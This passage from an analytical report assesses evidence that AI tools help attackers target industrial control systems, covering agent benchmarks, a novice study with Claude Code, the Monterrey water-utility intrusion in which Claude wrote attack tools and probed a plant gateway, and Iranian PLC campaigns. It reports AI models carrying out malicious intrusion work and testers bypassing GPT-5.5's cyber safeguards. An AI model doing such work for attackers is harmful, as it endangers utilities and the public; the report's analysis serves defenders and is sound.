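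The other company, Frenos, tested planning only. *AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Frenos gave ten models information about industrial targets and asked them to plan the steps to a specific objective. Three models produced a successful plan in about 90 percent of attempts. Three others that Frenos also considered to be at the frontier succeeded in 18 to 32 percent. Frenos did not name the models, so outsiders cannot tell whether the weaker ones lacked ability or refused to help. The agents also did not have to gather the information about the target, which was much of the work in past attacks. Frenos used a simple set-up and says that a better one might have raised the scores. Both firms sell security services and have a commercial interest in alarming results, which is a reason to want to see their full methods. Their findings do, however,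 point in the same direction as AISI's.

### Novices with agents

None of these tests measured how much skill the person behind the agent needs. An earlier study by RAND, an American research organisation, came closer. It gave novices and people with technical backgrounds up to eight hours to solve hacking challenges with the help of the best chatbots of August 2025. The chatbots made no statistically significant difference, and almost nobody solved the harder challenges.

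Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, gave the same challenges to Claude Code, an agent that anyone can install, running on models that were public by April 2026. It solved each one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The instructions contained no real hacking knowledge, and the supervisor did little beyond dealing with frozen processes. Much of the change probably came from using an agent, which does the work itself, instead of a chatbot, whose advice the user has to understand and carry out. The models had also improved.

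Cary and Cebul claimed that weaker attackers would gain nothing, partly because such attackers could not write the necessary code. The result undermines that reason but does not refute the claim. The challenges were capture-the-flag exercises, in which the player breaks into a deliberately vulnerable system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. They involved no industrial systems or defenders. The second study also included no novices. The researchers ran the agent themselves and inferred that a novice could have done the same. That is plausible for self-contained exercises, but less so for a long operation in which someone has to choose a target and recognise when the agent has gone wrong.

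PLCBench suggests that agents can also supply some of the engineering knowledge, at least for a small process and once they can reach the controller. But none of these studies tested whether an unskilled person with an agent could carry out a whole attack on a defended plant, from the first break-in to physical harm.

Weaker groups would also need a capable model that carries out malicious requests. According to The Decoder, AISI's expert testers took six hours to find a way around GPT-5.5's safeguards that worked on every malicious cyber request they tried. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but AISI could not verify the final version. A novice might find it easier to download an open-weight model, which runs on the user's own machines without the developer's supervision. In July 2026 AISI found that the leading open models matched the cyber abilities of closed models released four to seven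 months earlier. Open models have had mixed results on industrial tasks. DeepSeek V4 Pro, one of the open models in AISI's comparison, came last in PLCBench. In the Frenos study, the best foreign open-weight model produced a successful plan in 36 percent of attempts, more often than three of the frontier models.

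## Attacks observed since 2025, and how analysts read them

Investigators have also found AI tools in real intrusions. In the best-documented case, a break-in at a Mexican water utility, the attacker never reached the machinery. In 2026 other attackers disrupted water systems and destroyed equipment, but investigators have published no direct evidence that AI helped them.

### The water utility in Monterrey

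Between December 2025 and February 2026, an unknown attacker broke into several Mexican government organisations and stole large amounts of data. Gambit Security recovered a collection of the attacker's materials and asked Dragos to help analyse the part concerning a water and drainage utility in Monterrey. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* draws on more than 350 items, mostly malicious scripts that AI had written.

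The attacker used Anthropic's Claude to plan the intrusion and to write, test and run the tools. OpenAI's GPT models analysed the data that came back and summarised it in Spanish. Claude wrote a 17,000-line program for exploring the network and collecting passwords, and revised it whenever something failed. Its techniques were already public. Dragos thinks the AI did in hours what would normally have taken days or weeks.

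In January 2026, when the attacker was already inside the utility's office network, Claude surveyed it and found a server that passed data between the office and the industrial systems. Although nobody had told it anything about industrial equipment, Claude identified the server as a gateway towards the plant and rated it a valuable target. It then studied the manufacturer's documentation, drew up lists of likely passwords and tried them automatically. None worked, and Dragos found no sign that the attacker got into the industrial network by any other route.

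Dragos concluded that the attacker lacked meaningful knowledge of industrial systems and that Claude had supplied it. That counts against Cary and Cebul's view that weaker groups would gain nothing, because without Claude, someone looking for data to steal might well have ignored the server. But Claude only identified a commercial product and worked out what it was for, which takes much less knowledge than choosing which pump to stop. The attacker was still in the first stage of the two-stage scheme, and reasonably good passwords stopped them from going further.

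Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* gives the Monterrey case more weight. It argues that destructive attacks on industrial plants have been rare because the knowledge they require is scarce, and that a model able to explain an industrial gateway supplies that knowledge. But the article defines it as engineering knowledge, such as what will destroy a compressor, and Claude showed none of that in Monterrey.

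### AI-written scripts for Siemens controllers

On 19 August 2026, five US agencies warned of an "active threat" to Siemens PLCs. According to the NSA's *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026), attackers were using AI to write scripts that exploited known weaknesses, and disguising the scripts as ordinary monitoring software. They looked for poorly protected American PLCs that were reachable from the internet. The scripts could read and change a PLC's memory and program, and the attackers had already read and written some data.

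The agencies think the attackers were refining their methods on particular models and preparing to cause disruption later. They list equipment damage and safety incidents as possible consequences but report no disruption. They describe the activity without explaining how they know that AI wrote the scripts, so outsiders cannot check the evidence for this official finding.

The agencies did not name the attackers, and Greig (2026) calls them unidentified in *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools in attacks*. An Iranian-affiliated group was targeting Siemens PLCs in the United States at about the same time. The two campaigns may be the same, but the August advisory does not connect them.

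### The Iranian-affiliated campaign

Seven US government bodies had described that group's activity in April and updated their account in July. According to the FBI's *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026), the group had been disrupting PLCs at government facilities, water systems and energy companies since at least March. The attackers didn't need a sophisticated way in, because the PLCs' owners had left them open to the internet. They rented servers and connected using the manufacturers' own programming software.

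Once connected, the attackers copied the PLCs' programs, changed or deleted parts of them, and altered the data on operator screens. Some changes disabled alarms and emergency shutdowns, so a process could become unsafe without anyone noticing. At one American site, the attackers' program left the equipment working but overrode the instructions that kept it within safe limits. This combined harmful commands with concealment, and someone had to understand the original program well enough to find those instructions. A few victims had their operations disrupted and lost money.

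Cruder attacks, which require almost no process comprehension, also disrupted water utilities. TechRadar's *CISA says over 100 US water systems were targeted in July 2026* reports that attackers changed PLC passwords to lock operators out, or disconnected the PLCs from the network. Some utilities had to issue boil-water notices and run their equipment by hand for long periods. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) did not say who was responsible, though press reports blamed an Iranian state group.

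The FBI and its partners don't mention AI. Nor does IntelFusions' *CyberAv3ngers pre-positioned servers to hit water PLCs* (2026), which summarises a study by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks. Unit 42 attributes attacks on American and British water and energy organisations to CyberAv3ngers, a group that US agencies link to Iran's Revolutionary Guards. In late 2023 the group was known for putting political messages on operator screens. It then spent 18 months setting up rented servers with commercial engineering software and wrote no malware for the attacks, so patience and ordinary tools can explain much of its progress.

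The same group has used AI, however. In October 2024, OpenAI banned accounts that it linked to CyberAv3ngers, whose members had asked ChatGPT about industrial equipment and used it to draft scripts. IntelFusions' *Iranian OT hackers add AI to their attack workflow* (2026) reports that two years later, the intelligence company Recorded Future found a configuration for a tool that gives access to several AI models through one interface on servers that the group probably used. Other servers in the group's network were communicating with infrastructure that hosts Claude, though Recorded Future has not confirmed any specific misuse. These findings make it likely that the group's members work with AI, but they don't establish what AI contributed to the attacks on American water systems.

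### Destroyed refrigeration equipment

The clearest physical damage came from an attack on a large food plant in Israel in May 2026. NPR's *A new cold war* (2026) reports that office printers began printing threats, malicious code appeared on company computers, and an engineer then smelled smoke from the industrial freezers. The attackers had taken over the refrigeration controllers during the night, disabled alerts and run the compressors until they failed. Production stopped for more than a week. Profero, the Israeli company that handled the response, attributes the attack to Iranian military hackers.

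Omri Segev Moyal, who heads Profero, believes AI helped. He told NPR that the attackers moved very rapidly from experimenting with the system to understanding it, and then tried more configurations in a short time than a human could. He infers AI use from this speed, and NPR mentions no recovered AI tools or conversations. An ordinary script can also try many configurations quickly, as CRASHOVERRIDE's search modules did with device names in 2016. It is harder for a script to explain how quickly the attackers learned the system, but practice might explain it. Hackers appear to have attacked the refrigeration of a small Israeli grocery chain in March, and Moyal thinks the method was developed gradually.

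Others took the attack as evidence of expertise. Kaspersky ICS CERT's *APT and financial attacks on industrial organizations in Q2 2026* (2026) credits the attackers with a considerable understanding of how refrigeration systems work and where their safety is weak. Help Net Security agrees, and doesn't mention AI in connection with the plant. If the attackers were experts, the case supports Cary and Cebul's emphasis on process comprehension. If they found a destructive configuration largely by trial and error, that partly replaced comprehension, as it did for the agents in PLCBench. Moyal's description includes some expertise and some trial and error.

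A much larger attack followed in France. On 11 and 12 October 2026, according to IntelFusions, somebody changed settings on refrigeration controllers at more than 700 shops, causing fires, equipment damage and tens of millions of euros in food losses. France blamed a unit of the Revolutionary Guards' cyber command. Recorded Future thinks CyberAv3ngers probably belongs to that unit, but it has not linked the group's servers to the attack or established whether AI played any part (Sabin, 2026, *Iran's hackers are gearing up for AI-powered disruption*).

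Whether or not the attackers used AI, the French case is a problem for Cary and Cebul's argument that transferable attacks may only be able to disrupt equipment, not damage it. Supermarkets use similar controllers at hundreds of sites, and the attackers damaged equipment at scale. Refineries are much less uniform, so the argument may still hold for the sites Cary and Cebul mainly had in mind.

### New capabilities, or cheaper ones

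The agencies behind the Siemens advisory wrote that AI is "dramatically reducing the technical expertise and time required" to develop working attack scripts for industrial systems. Dragos wrote that current models "do not provide novel ICS or OT-specific capabilities". The two statements are compatible, because the agencies were describing the skill and time an attack takes and Dragos was describing what kinds of attack are possible. An AI-written script that exploits a published weakness in a Siemens PLC lets a person who could not have written it carry out an attack that was already possible for more skilled attackers.

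Dragos accepts much of this. It says that attackers will need less industrial knowledge as AI tools get better at interpreting industrial systems, and that Claude shortened the search for the gateway in Monterrey. The agencies' account differs mostly in emphasis, describing scripts assembled from public information and aimed at known flaws.

The size of the saving is unclear, because neither the agencies nor Dragos measured it against attackers working without AI. The industrial security company Claroty told Sabin that it had used AI to recreate six months of manual research on a make of refrigeration equipment in 28 minutes, for about $6. That is striking, even though Claroty knew what it was looking for. But the research was about equipment, and an attacker would still need access to a particular site and some idea of what would cause harm there.

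Dragos's judgement may also be becoming outdated. Dragos based its account on an intrusion that ended in February 2026, and by August the best agent in PLCBench could keep a small simulated process in a harmful state. Nobody has publicly reported a real attack in which an agent did the same.

The Iranian-affiliated campaign suggests that novel methods are the wrong thing to worry about. The attackers caused disruption using software that any engineer can buy, against PLCs that should not have been online. Kaspersky ICS CERT (2026) wrote in May that most attacks on important production equipment result from trivial security failings. If existing methods already work well enough, making them easier to carry out can increase the number of attacks even if the methods don't improve.

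A rise in attacks is poor evidence that AI caused the increase. Iran was at war with the United States in 2026, and the FBI and its partners say the Iranian campaign had escalated, probably in response to the hostilities. Sean Tufts of Claroty told Sabin that geopolitics was driving more of the increase in industrial hacking than AI was. Cary and Cebul expected more reliable tools to make states more willing to attack, but Iran seems to have become more willing first, for reasons other than better tools.

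### Why AI use is hard to see

Investigators know about Claude's role in Monterrey because Gambit recovered the attacker's materials, which was unusually lucky. At the Israeli food plant the attackers destroyed forensic evidence, and an attacker who asks a chatbot how a controller works leaves no evidence of it at the victim's site. The company that runs the chatbot may notice, as OpenAI did in 2024, but it can't if the attacker runs an open-weight model on a private computer. The FBI's silence about AI therefore doesn't show that the Iranian-affiliated group worked without it.

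Analysts who expect AI may also wrongly see it in any attack that is fast or well written. "AI-generated" can describe anything from a script that a model drafted and an expert corrected to a tool that a novice could not have understood. The Siemens advisory doesn't say where in that range its examples fall.

Many analysts of these attacks work for companies that sell security. Dragos played down fears of AI attacking infrastructure by itself, which it could easily have exaggerated, and this makes its account more credible. But it also advised that firewalls, patches and better passwords will not be enough without monitoring of industrial networks, which it sells. The government advisories don't have this commercial conflict of interest, but they leave out evidence that outsiders would need to check them.

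### Whom analysts expect to gain

Kaspersky's researchers expect weaker attackers to benefit. They point out that industrial companies increasingly use AI models for work on their own plants, and argue that attackers will one day exploit the knowledge these models are accumulating. They think AI will soon enable ordinary attackers to do what once took specialists. This is nearly the opposite of Cary and Cebul's forecast. Kaspersky gives no date for the change and no measurements to support its prediction. Its main example of AI used against an industrial network is the failed login attempts in Monterrey.

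Another of Kaspersky's cases involved malware built to sabotage Israeli water treatment and desalination plants. A logic error made it delete itself before it did anything, and its code for communicating with industrial equipment was incomplete. Help Net Security blames a lack of engineering knowledge, but the faults it describes are largely programming faults, and AI agents are good at programming. This suggests that AI could help a weak attacker like this one well before it helps someone who needs to understand a refinery.

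The experts in *AI is making critical infrastructure easier to attack* (Sabin, 2026) talk mainly about state-backed hackers. Markus Mueller of Nozomi Networks, an industrial security company, said that attackers might once have had to obtain a device or study its manuals before targeting it, and that AI now saves them much of that effort. The experts don't think AI has fundamentally changed how attackers get in.

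CyberAv3ngers is the kind of group these analysts mean, and it fits neither of Cary and Cebul's categories well. It had government support and plenty of time, but in 2023 it was mostly defacing screens. By 2026, the attackers in the campaign against American PLCs were rewriting safety instructions. If AI helps mid-level groups like this most, a forecast that divides attackers into the capable and the weak will miss the largest effect. Public evidence is not yet enough to tell how much of the change came from AI and how much from three years of practice.

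Alspach (2026), in *How AI Is Transforming OT Security, Critical Infrastructure Threats*, reports that security specialists expect AI to help protect industrial systems that have long been difficult to secure, but also to make them easier to attack.

### No public case of a learned model of a plant

The AI described in published accounts of these attacks is a general-purpose language model that writes code and explains equipment. None of the accounts describes an attacker training a model on a plant's data or using one to generate false sensor readings, both of which Cary and Cebul foresaw. The Iranian-affiliated group did put false data on operator screens, but the FBI and its partners describe this as direct tampering and do not suggest that a model generated the data.

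The attackers had little reason to go further, because many of their targets were open to the internet and changing a password or a setting was enough. The experiments by Feng and Erba and their colleagues addressed the harder problem of evading a plant's anomaly detection.

The absence of a public case is still only weak evidence, because such methods are meant to keep sabotage from being noticed. In 2026, researchers found malware called fast16, with components from 2005, that had been built to corrupt engineering simulations, including simulations of nuclear explosions. It had stayed out of public view for about two decades.

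The Siemens advisory does touch on data historians, the source of data that worried Cary and Cebul most. Among many other recommendations, it advises plants to connect them through one-way gateways where appropriate. These gateways let records leave the industrial network but let nothing back in, so an intruder in the office network cannot use the connection to reach the machinery. If the plant sends a copy of the records to its office network, however, an intruder there could still steal them, as Cary and Cebul feared.
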